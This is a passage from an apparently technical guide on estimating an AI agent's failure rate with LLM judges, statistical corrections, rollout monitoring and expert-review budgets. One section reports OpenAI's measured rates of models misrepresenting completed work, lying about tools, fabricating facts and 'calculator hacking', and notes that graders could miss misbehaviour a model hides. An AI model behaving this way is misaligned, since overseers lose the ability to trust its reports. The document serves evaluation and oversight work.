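The judge is much more useful for the riskier kinds of run. This table gives the effective sample size of 100 human grades, assuming the judge has the same error rates everywhere:

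| Kind of run | Failure rate | Rogan–Gladen | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 26 | 39 | 126 |
| Money-moving | 8% | 87 | 129 | 187 |
| Account-closing | 20% | 161 | 229 | 261 |
| All | 2.84% | 35 | 54 | 135 |

If the judge has graded far more runs than people have, Rogan–Gladen beats human grades alone when $R^2$ is above one half, and untuned prediction-powered inference does so when the best $\lambda$ is above one half. For this judge, that means failure rates of at least 9.5% and 5.8%, respectively. Both methods lose their advantage when most runs fail. The tuned method has no such threshold, because with a useless judge $\lambda$ goes to zero, which leaves the estimate from human grades alone.

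A company may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that converts this limit into a share of flagged runs. For the support judge, a 5% failure limit corresponds to flagging 9% of runs. The test then lowers this threshold to about 7.4% to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The true flagged share is 7.27%, so the agent would pass only a little more than half the time. A test using the 600 human grades alone would pass it about 86% of the time.

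Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test has less power than prediction-powered methods, but they accept this because the test shows how good the judge is. They also measured how much power the test loses because the judge's error rates have to be estimated. For the support agent, this loss is very large. If the company knew both error rates exactly, it could use 50,000 verdicts to estimate the agent's underlying failure rate to within 0.3 points.

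### Tests on simulated and real data

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, with 10,000 runs at each of 21 true failure rates between 0% and 100%. In each run, the judge graded 1,000 answers and people graded another 200. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true failure rate, except near the few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every rate.

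The human-graded set in the main simulation had 100 failed and 100 good answers, a mix that random sampling wouldn't produce for an agent that rarely fails.

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to choose the mix of failed and good items after a small pilot, which shortened their intervals. The method would do little to narrow the support agent's interval. Even with the best possible mix, 27 failed and 573 good runs, the Rogan–Gladen margin would be ±2.2.

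For real data, they used human votes from Arena (also called Chatbot Arena) and estimated how often each of six models wins. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration, the correction removed most of the bias. But when they compared seven judges on one model's win rate, none was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to give a better estimate than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest.

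A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right more than 85% of the time to pass this threshold, even at a win rate of 50%, where the correction helps most. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human preferences, GPT-4.1 mini did pass it when judging GPT-4's win rate. A judge below the threshold may still be useful, because the comparison covers only Rogan–Gladen, and the same verdicts could have helped the tuned method.

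Removing bias can even make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked the six Arena models from the judge's verdicts and checked how often the order matched the human one exactly:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

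GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models almost correctly, and a correction based on few human votes mostly added noise. The correction helped when four times as many votes were used for calibration.

Chen and colleagues also used Arena votes, for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as human labels. They repeated the random split 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals:

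| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| Untuned prediction-powered | 0.35–0.44 | slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers three-quarters or more of all possible win rates is nearly useless. These judges were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The tuned method did far better than the other corrections, but a plain 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges don't seem to have added anything useful to them.

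A test by Merad and colleagues is closer to the support company's problem. They used R-Judge, a collection of 568 conversations between users and AI agents, in which experts had marked whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each conversation with a short instruction and no examples. It marked 65.5% of the conversations as risky, compared with the experts' 52.5%. According to GLIDE's *Case Study*, the notebook that documents the test, the judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59 and kappa was 0.57.

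Merad and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the risk rate, and repeated this 1,000 times with different labels. They compared tuned correction on a random sample, tuned correction within five strata (such as finance and programming), and a version that sampled more labels where the judge was unsure. All three gave valid intervals, 16% to 20% narrower than those from the 100 labels alone. The stratified version did best, with an average effective sample size of 157. Intervals from the judge's verdicts alone were even narrower but missed the true rate far too often.

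The gain is about what the theory predicts. A correlation of 0.59 means an $R^2$ of 0.35, and with 568 conversations the formula gives an effective sample size of 140 for the version without strata. The support judge has a higher $J$ than this one, but with it 100 human grades would have an effective sample size of only 135, because failures are much rarer in its traffic.

### How many human reviews are still needed

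*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns the question round and asks how many human reviews a study needs if it also has a judge. Suppose a conventional calculation calls for $n^*$ human grades. If the judge grades $N$ items and people grade a random $n$ of them, the precision is the same when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)(1-R^2), \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1 - R^2\,n^*/N}.$$

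The $1/N$ term is the uncertainty that would remain if people graded all $N$ items. The other term is the uncertainty added by using the judge for items that people didn't grade, and it is small when the judge predicts human grades well.

With $R^2 = 0.70$ and 2,000 judged items, 65 human reviews give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews would without the judge. With only 400 judged items, it takes 93. Adding more judged items can never reduce the number of human reviews below $n^*(1-R^2)$, where $n^*$ is the number needed without the judge. In this example, that minimum is 60. A judge with an $R^2$ of 0.1 saves very few human reviews. If 100 would be needed without that judge, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 only reduces the human reviews from 95 to 92.

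With the correction, about 445 human reviews of the support agent's work would give as precise an estimate as 600 without it. To estimate the failure rate to within half a point, the company would need roughly 3,130 reviews instead of 4,240, or a little over five weeks of work instead of seven. That reduction is worthwhile, but the company would still need people to do most of the reviews.

The formula requires a value for $R^2$ before the study begins, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overstate it. This risk is especially serious when failures are rare. On a test set in which half the runs fail, the support judge would have an $R^2$ of 0.65. A company that planned with this figure would schedule about 214 reviews, expecting an estimate as precise as one from 600 reviews without the judge. On live traffic, the estimate would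 be only as precise as one from about 290 such reviews.

Even a random sample leaves $R^2$ uncertain. One week's interval for the detection rate, 59% to 94%, corresponds to an $R^2$ between about 0.13 and 0.31. Planning with a value near the bottom of that range is safer.

$R^2$ is also the best single number for choosing a judge for this purpose. The more cautious judge from the previous section (60% detection rate, 1% false alarm rate) has a lower $J$ than the support judge but a higher $R^2$, 0.37. It would raise the effective sample size of 600 human grades to about 950, compared with 810 for the support judge. For an agent that rarely fails, it often helps to rewrite the judge's prompt to avoid false alarms, even if the judge then misses more failures. This advice doesn't apply to a judge that picks runs for people to review.

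### If the failure rate changes after calibration

So far the human grades and the judge's verdicts come from the same week. A company may want to save money by reusing old human grades with new verdicts. Suppose it graded its runs when the failure rate was 2.84%, and the rate has since risen by half, to 4.26%. The judge's error rates are unchanged, so it now flags 8.41% of runs. Ignoring sampling error, the methods would give:

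| Method | Estimate (truth 4.26%) | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Old human grades alone | 2.84% | the failure rate |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 3.98% | the average difference between human and judge |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.21% | the failure rates among flagged and unflagged runs |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.26% | the detection and false alarm rates |

Only the Rogan–Gladen method estimates the failure rate correctly here. The judge's precision, which is the share of its flagged failures that are real, rises with the failure rate, so the old figure of 33% no longer applies. The tuned method gives the least variable estimates when the human grades are fresh, but it performs badly here because it puts most of its weight on the old human failure rate.

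Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while the untuned method and a method based on the failure rates among flagged and unflagged items did not.

Because of this robustness, Rogan–Gladen can use human grades from earlier weeks. If the judge's error rates have been stable for six weeks, the company can estimate them from all 3,600 human grades, even if the agent's failure rate has changed. The margin for the current week then falls from ±2.2 to ±0.9, which is smaller than the tuned method's margin with one week's grades.

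The condition is strict, however. If the false alarm rate had risen from 5% to 6% and the company still assumed 5%, it would estimate a failure rate of 4.05% for an agent that still fails 2.84% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* shows that when failures are rare, a mistake in the assumed false alarm rate causes far more bias than an equal mistake in the detection rate. For the support agent, the ratio is 34 to 1. A change in the kind of requests can raise the false alarm rate even if nobody changes the judge's prompt. For example, if the judge raises more false alarms on long runs, its overall false alarm rate rises when runs get longer.

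Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately in groups such as short and long runs, correcting each group and then combining the results. The calibration set has few failed runs, and dividing it this way leaves even fewer in each group.

### Choosing a method

A company that can still choose which runs people review should use the judge's flags to draw the sample. Oversampling flagged runs gave a margin of ±0.78, compared with ±1.14 for tuning a simple random sample. Further correction then adds little, as Liu and colleagues found with their score bins. If the judge only passes or flags runs, its verdicts can't correct the estimate any further within the passed or flagged group, because every run in a group has the same verdict.

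If the company has already drawn a simple random sample, or wants one it can reuse for other questions, tuned prediction-powered inference is the best default. If the sample is stratified, the company can compute a separate $\lambda$ for each stratum, which helps if the judge is better at grading some kinds of run than others. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human grades per stratum for the usual confidence intervals, and a bootstrap method for smaller samples.

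When failures are rare, having many grades doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. In about one week in 13, a random sample of 600 would contain no failure that the judge had missed. The judge would then appear never to miss one, and the calculated interval would be too narrow. Neither 50 grades nor a bootstrap solves this problem, so the company should pool several weeks of grades before relying on the interval.

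When human grades are very scarce, another option is the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, which estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together while keeping the error rates within a plausible range computed from the human grades. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A stratified version reduced it by up to about 30%. The method introduces some bias if the range is wrong, and the theory doesn't yet cover using the same grades both to set the range and to make the estimate.

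Rogan–Gladen is the method to use when the human grades are older than the judge's verdicts and the agent's failure rate may have changed. The company should still grade some fresh runs to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed, and it should repeat this check before applying those rates to a new version of the agent. There is little reason to use the untuned method, since tuning takes one more line of code.

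No formula helps much when the judge is poor. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution when $J$ is low instead of switching to another correction. If $R^2$ is below about 0.1, even the tuned method adds at most 11% to the effective sample size, and the company can report the human grades alone.

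## Repeating the measurement as a new version is rolled out

Companies keep changing their agents, and a failure rate measured for one version doesn't carry over to the next. When the support company has a new version ready, it can send 10% of the traffic to that version, keep the rest on the old one, and grade samples from both until it knows enough to decide whether to expand or stop the rollout.

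### Two versions side by side

Failure rates can change for reasons unrelated to the version, such as a holiday rush or a payments outage. If both versions work in the same week, these events affect them equally, which makes the comparison fairer than the simpler one between the new version's first week and last month's figures for the old one. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates across several OpenAI releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

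A script should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on the same version. If customers volunteer for the new version, or staff give it the easy requests first, any difference in failure rates may come from the requests rather than the version. A run should count towards the version that received the request, even if that version hands it off. Otherwise, a version that hands every difficult case to a person would look better than it is.

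The company should split its reviews evenly between the two versions rather than in proportion to traffic. With 300 reviews of each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be ±2.7 percentage points, compared with ±4.4 for 60 reviews of the new version and 540 of the old. These margins don't account for several runs coming from one customer. Both versions need the same rubric, reviewers and judge. Even if the queue hides the version, a new greeting or layout can reveal it, so the review tool should remove such clues where it can.

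If reviewers need a week to grade runs, a decision at the end of the second week is based on runs from the first, while the new version keeps working. If the new version fails twice as often as the old one, it causes 142 extra failures a week at 10% of traffic and 1,420 at full traffic. Program checks and judge flags are available the same day, so the company can pause the rollout if failed checks or flags rise sharply. It should wait for the human grades before expanding the rollout.

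### Why weekly checks mislead

A rollout invites repeated checks. If the company tests each week's fresh sample at the 5% level, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm every time. After $t$ independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^t,$$

which is 46% after 12 weeks and 93% after a year. Pooling all the grades so far makes the checks overlap, but 12 of them still give a false alarm about 20% of the time.

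The company could plan exactly 12 checks and run each at a 0.4% false-alarm rate. That keeps the total chance of a false alarm near 5%, but it makes each week's margin of error almost 50% wider, and the company can't add a thirteenth check later.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the GLIDE library, simulates weekly checks on an assistant that gives false information in 28% of conversations, where the limit is 30%. Each week a model judge reads 100 conversations and people grade 20 of them. The true rate stays the same for all 50 weeks, but ordinary weekly confidence intervals raise false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. A *confidence sequence* computed from the same data raises none, even though its settings allow a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

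### How a confidence sequence works

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the truth at once, so the company can look every week and stop whenever it likes. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the library's guide to the method, explains it through a bet. The steps are:

1. Fix a limit for the failure rate and a total false alarm budget $\delta$, such as 5%. Each week, estimate the failure rate, and let $\bar R_t$ be the average of the first $t$ estimates.
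2. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets every week that the estimate will be higher than the true rate. Let $S_t$ be the total amount by which the estimates have exceeded the true rates. Let $V_t$ measure how noisy they are, by adding up the squared gap between each estimate and the average of the earlier ones. With a stake $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t = \exp\big(\beta S_t - \psi(\beta)V_t\big), \qquad \psi(\beta) = -\ln(1-\beta)-\beta.$$

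3. The second term is a charge for noise. It is large enough that, if the estimates are unbiased, the gambler can't expect to gain. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance of ever reaching a wealth of $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. With a 5% budget, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins.
4. The best stake depends on facts nobody knows in advance, so average the wealth over all stakes from 0 to 1.
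5. Find the overshoot $u(V_t)$ at which the averaged wealth would reach $1/\delta$. With probability of at least $1-\delta$, the real overshoot never gets that high, so the true average failure rate never falls below

$$L_t = \bar R_t - \frac{u(V_t)}{t}.$$

6. Raise an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds the limit.

The weekly estimate can come from human grades alone or from the tuned prediction-powered method, which adds the judge's verdicts. The weight $\lambda$ on those verdicts must come from earlier weeks, because choosing it from the same week's grades could bias the estimate.

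This version of the method works poorly for the support company because it treats each week's estimate as a single observation that could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. With a 5% budget, $u$ is at least 4.5, so after 12 weeks the lower bound is at least 37 points below the average. With a limit of 3.5%, the agent would have to fail more than 40% of the time to cause an alarm by then.

Merad and colleagues describe a second monitor that uses each week's standard error. Its lower bound is

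$$L_t = \bar R_t - \sqrt{\frac{2(v_t\eta^2+1)}{t^2\eta^2}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sqrt{v_t\eta^2+1}}{2\delta}\right)},$$

where $v_t$ is the sum of the squared standard errors so far and $\eta$ sets the week in which the bound is tightest. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human grades per batch. For an agent that fails 2.84% of the time, with 600 human grades a week and a bound that is tightest in week 12, the distance between the average and the bound would be:

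| Week | Confidence sequence | Ordinary bound, valid for one look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 points | 1.12 points |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 26 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Allowing for a check every week makes the margin about 1.7 times as wide in week 12 as it would be otherwise. If the company's limit is a 3.5% failure rate and it releases a version that fails 4.26% of the time, the monitor would typically raise an alarm around week 10 using human grades alone, or around week 7 using the model judge's grades as well.

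During the side-by-side phase, the company can put the weekly difference between the versions and its standard error into the same formula. With 300 reviews of each version a week, the company would typically detect a rise from 2.84% to 4.26% after about nine weeks, and a doubling after three or four.

### Measured false alarms and delays

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tested the betting method on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches each, allowing a total false alarm rate of 20%. When the failure rate stayed below the limit, repeated ordinary intervals exceeded the allowed false alarm rate, while the confidence sequences almost never raised an alarm. When the failure rate jumped by 12.5 to 22.5 points, the monitor that used both human grades and judge verdicts detected the jump more often and sooner than the one that used only human grades.

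In a test with real models, the judge's labels made the alarm come only slightly earlier. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a small model that answered quiz questions. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 that only a larger model had labelled. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the larger model's labels and at about step 530 without them. False alarms stayed below the 15% target.

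Better judges led to earlier alarms. With weights tuned on earlier data, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Human labels were still necessary. In a separate image test, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

All these monitors average the results since monitoring began, so a long run of good results delays the alarm. In a second simulation in the GLIDE tutorial, the rate of false information begins to climb after week 15 and passes the 30% limit in week 18. The monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate is about 55%. The support company would have a similar problem if it kept one average across versions. After 26 weeks at a 2.84% failure rate, the average would take another 23 weeks to pass 3.5% if a new version failed 4.26% of the time. The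 company should start a new average with each version. For gradual changes within one version, GLIDE suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

A monitor should also ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a warning should depend on whether performance has worsened, not merely on whether the inputs have changed. Their sequential tests also work when labels arrive late and in batches, as human grades do.

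### When only the old version has human grades

To save money, the company might measure the judge's error rates on the old version and use them to correct the judge's figures for both. Imagine that the new version fails just as often but describes its failures more persuasively, so the judge's detection rate drops from 85% to 60%. The judge now flags 6.56% of runs. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

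$$\frac{0.0656-0.05}{0.85-0.05} = 1.95\%,$$

although the true rate is still 2.84%. The company would report that failures had fallen by almost a third. The new version could even fail 4.1% of the time and look no worse than the old one.

Fiedler derives a general formula for this error. If the true failure rate is $x$, and the judge's detection and false alarm rates on the new version differ from the old ones by $\Delta d$ and $\Delta f$, the estimate is wrong by

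$$\frac{x\,\Delta d + (1-x)\,\Delta f}{J_{\text{old}}}.$$

A poor judge has a small $J$, which magnifies any mismatch. Grading more of the old version's runs doesn't help, because the formula describes the error that remains with unlimited data.

Fiedler's test on maths questions shows how easily this can produce a false winner. Gemma 3 answered 73.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 73.5%, so Gemma's true lead was 0.3 percentage points. Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model with labelled answers and Gemma as the challenger without any. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

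| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, calibrated on each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

The shared correction was further from the truth than no correction, and its intervals wrongly ruled out a tie. The tuned method used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models.

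A check of the judge wouldn't have given a clear warning. For both judges, the 95% interval for the difference in $J$ between the models included zero, so each judge's quality could have been the same for both models. In biology, the check did reveal a large difference. Gemma's true lead there was 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 or 22 points behind, depending on the judge. Even separate calibration overstated the lead, at about 14 or 15 points.

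The company therefore needs human grades for the new version. It doesn't need many to detect a drop as large as the one in the example. If the judge flags 12 of 20 failed runs, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 39% to 78%, which excludes 85%. Finding 20 failures takes about 700 random reviews, or a little over two weeks at 300 a week.

### Other changes that break the comparison

The failure rate that a company reports can change even when the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Here is what could happen to the support agent's 2.84%:

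| Change | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|
| A new judge prompt cuts false alarms from 5% to 3%, but the company still corrects for 5% | 0.4% |
| Account closings grow from 2% to 6% of traffic and replace routine runs | 3.6% |
| The rubric starts to fail runs that promise a refund date, which affects 2% of good runs | 4.8% |
| Developers tune the agent until the judge detects 60% of failures, but the company still assumes 85% | 1.95% |

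The company should record the judge's exact model, prompt and settings, and change them only on purpose. As Fiedler notes, it can measure a new judge's error rates on runs that people have already graded. It doesn't need new human grades for this. It should also have the new judge regrade a sample from earlier weeks, so that results from before and after the change can be compared. Williams and colleagues likewise recalculated older test results for GPT-5 after OpenAI had changed its graders.

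**New kinds of task.** The 3.6% in the table is correct, since customers do experience more failures, but it doesn't mean the agent has become worse. To check whether it has, the company can report a second figure that weights each kind of run by its old share of traffic, which here would still be 2.84%. A task new to the agent needs its own stratum and its own human grades, because nobody knows how well the judge assesses it.

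When the rubric is revised, reviewers should grade the same runs under both the old and new versions for one week, and the company should report both rates. The company also has to update the model judge's prompt and recalibrate the judge to match the new rubric. Reviewers' standards can shift even when the rubric stays the same. To detect this, the company can keep a fixed set of 200 graded runs, half of them failures, and mix a few into the queue each week with the old grades hidden. If reviewers pass runs that they used to fail, their standards have loosened.

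Suppose developers tune the agent by trying ten prompts and keeping the one the judge flags least often. If all ten fail equally often, the developers will tend to pick the one whose failures the judge misses. This effect gets stronger as they try more versions. Developers should tune with one judge while the company measures with another, whose prompt and verdicts the developers don't see. Both judges may still miss the same failures, so the release decision should rest on fresh human grades of the tuned version, including runs that neither judge flagged.

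### OpenAI's forecasts with frozen graders

OpenAI has tested how well a company can predict a new version's misbehaviour before releasing it. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. A GPT-5 model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with a fixed prompt for each. After the release, the same GPT-5 model checked the new model's real traffic with the same prompts, so a change of grader could not explain a gap between forecast and result.

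The main test was GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 conversations from March 2026 among the 1.3 million in the study. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
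| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from simulated deployment were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and earlier releases. The forecasts were most useful for large changes. When disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

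The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The team had improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and filed new forecasts in April, so these weren't true advance predictions, although nobody on the team had looked at the results before filing them.

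The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and the rate tripled when it had been expected to fall. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again in the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software that generated the replies caused the differences, and has since changed it.

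The simulation had other strengths. An automatic search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. Models also behaved less as if they were being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

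Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change real records. In simulations of 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, another model made up the tools' responses. It had access to the original run, a copy of the code and past tool results. A model asked to tell the real runs from the simulated ones did no better than guessing. The support company could test a new version on stored requests in a similar way, without letting it issue real refunds.

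The graders are the weak point. Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated them for its earlier safety reports, but they don't report the graders' agreement with people, detection rates or false alarm rates. A frozen grader makes the same kinds of mistake before and after release, so a forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong. If GPT-5.4 hid some misbehaviour better than its predecessor, the graders would miss it in both the forecast and the later measurement.

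At such low rates, a few false alarms can distort the result. A grader that wrongly flagged one good reply in 12,000 would by itself produce the rate of 8.3 per 100,000 for claims of background work. Having people grade a few hundred flagged replies would show how many of the flags were right. Learning how many cases the graders missed would take far more work, because even if they missed half of all calculator hacking, 10,000 unflagged replies would contain only three or four examples.

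## Paying for expert review in specialised fields

Someone with a few days' training can check whether a refund matches the item's price. But when an agent drafts contracts, closes a company's books or recommends a treatment, often only a lawyer, an accountant or a doctor can tell whether it did the job properly. Their time is expensive, so the company using the agent has to work out how many expert grades it needs and where cheaper graders will do.

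### What one expert grade costs

Reading the run is the largest cost but not the only one. Suppose the support company needed specialists who charge $180 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each run. With invented figures for the other items, one graded run costs $60:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per graded run |
|---|---|---|
| First grade | 15 minutes at $180 an hour | $45.00 |
| Second grade | a quarter of runs | $11.25 |
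| Settling disputes | a third expert grades the 12% of double-graded runs on which the first two disagree | $1.35 |
| Training | four hours per expert, spread over 300 runs | $2.40 |
| Total | | $60.00 |

Grading 600 runs a week would then cost $36,000, or nearly $1.9 million a year, and require about five full-time experts. The time spent on each run affects the cost most, because every expense except training grows with it. The step-by-step labels in *OSWorld-Pro* took 5 to 20 hours per task, which would cost $900 to $3,600 per task at $180 an hour.

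Published prices for expert review are rough. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgment as an example. Merad and colleagues put expert review in healthcare, law and finance at several dollars per item, without giving a source. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label data. At $500 an hour, the $60 grade would cost $167. None of these figures comes from a survey of what companies pay, so a company that needs lawyers, accountants or senior engineers should time a small pilot and ask for quotes.

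Model judges are much cheaper than expert reviewers. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) uses an estimate of $24 for judging one model's answers to 805 instructions, or about 3 cents per answer. The paper's own judges, run on rented processors, cost about 0.05 cents per verdict. Judging a long agent run costs more than judging a single answer. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the judges cost about 5 cents per task with the smallest model and 82 cents with the largest.

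### The cheapest mix of expert and judge grades

The tuned correction combines $n$ expert grades with $N$ judge verdicts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single expert grade and $R^2$ the squared correlation between expert and judge, the variance of the estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-R^2}{n} + \frac{R^2}{N}\right].$$

An expert grade costs $c_h$ and a verdict $c_j$. One more expert grade lowers the variance by about $\sigma^2(1-R^2)/n^2$, and one more verdict lowers it by about $\sigma^2R^2/N^2$. As in Neyman allocation, the best mix is the one where the two gains are equal, here per dollar:

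$$\frac{1-R^2}{c_h\,n^2} = \frac{R^2}{c_j\,N^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}\cdot\frac{c_j}{c_h}}.$$

With expert grades at $60, verdicts at 5 cents and the support judge's $R^2$ of 0.26, the ratio is 0.049, or about one expert grade for every 20 judged runs. The table shows, for judges of different quality, the cheapest way to match the precision of 600 expert grades.

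| $R^2$ | Judged runs per expert grade | Expert grades | Judged runs | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 600 | 0 | $36,000 |
| 0.10 | 11.5 | 545 | 6,300 | $33,000 |
| 0.26 | 20.5 | 452 | 9,300 | $27,600 |
| 0.37 | 26.5 | 386 | 10,300 | $23,700 |
| 0.70 | 52.9 | 188 | 9,900 | $11,800 |

The judge's accuracy matters far more than its price. Even a free judge can save at most a fraction $R^2$ of the cost, so making the support judge free would save only another $900 a week. Replacing it with the more cautious judge, whose $R^2$ is 0.37, would save $3,900. A judge that cost 82 cents per run would be worth the money if it raised $R^2$ from 0.26 to above about 0.35. These figures exclude the cost of writing and testing the judge.

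*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule of this kind for any pair of cheap and expensive graders. The paper uses the judge's scores unadjusted, and advises against using the judge if its average squared error is about as large as the variance of the human grades or larger. The support judge's raw verdicts fail that test because their error is 0.053 and the variance of the human grades is 0.028. The company can fix this by replacing each flag with 0.33 and each pass with 0.005, the failure rates in those two groups. The error then falls to 0.020, and the paper's rule gives the same ratio of one in 20.

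*The RAT* (2026) found the same limit with real data. It used GPT-4o mini to judge systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and the judge passed many bad answers. The paper concluded that large numbers of these verdicts can't replace even a modest number of human grades.

The ratio assumes that experts grade a random selection of the judged runs. The company can save much more if the judge reads all 50,000 runs and the company then oversamples the flagged ones for expert grading. About 205 expert grades would then match 600 random ones, and would cost $12,300 plus $2,500 for the judge. But only about 132 of those grades would go to unflagged runs. In more than half of all weeks, the experts would find no missed failures among those runs, so the company would have to pool grades from several weeks.

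Angelopoulos and colleagues also work out the cheapest form of active sampling, in which an expert always reviews a run if the judge's expected error is above a certain level. But the company needs to know where the judge goes wrong before paying for the grades that would reveal this. The researchers call this a "cold-start" problem. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* suggests that the gain from reviewing different groups of items at different rates is often modest. With two groups, separate rates saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews when $R^2$ was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

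A company that only wants to rank several versions may need fewer expert grades than the ratio implies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and applies it with GPT-5 as the expert and a model about 16 times cheaper as the judge. Under the rule, about 17% of items would need expert labels. The experiments used only 5% and still reached 94% ranking accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything with GPT-5.

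### Four ways to need less expert time

Trained generalists can review runs first and refer the ones they mark as failures to experts. Suppose the generalists cost $10 per run and mark as failures 80% of the runs that truly failed and 1% of the good ones. Experts who check only the referred runs will miss the other 20% of failures. They would also miss some failures if they read only the runs that a model judge flags.

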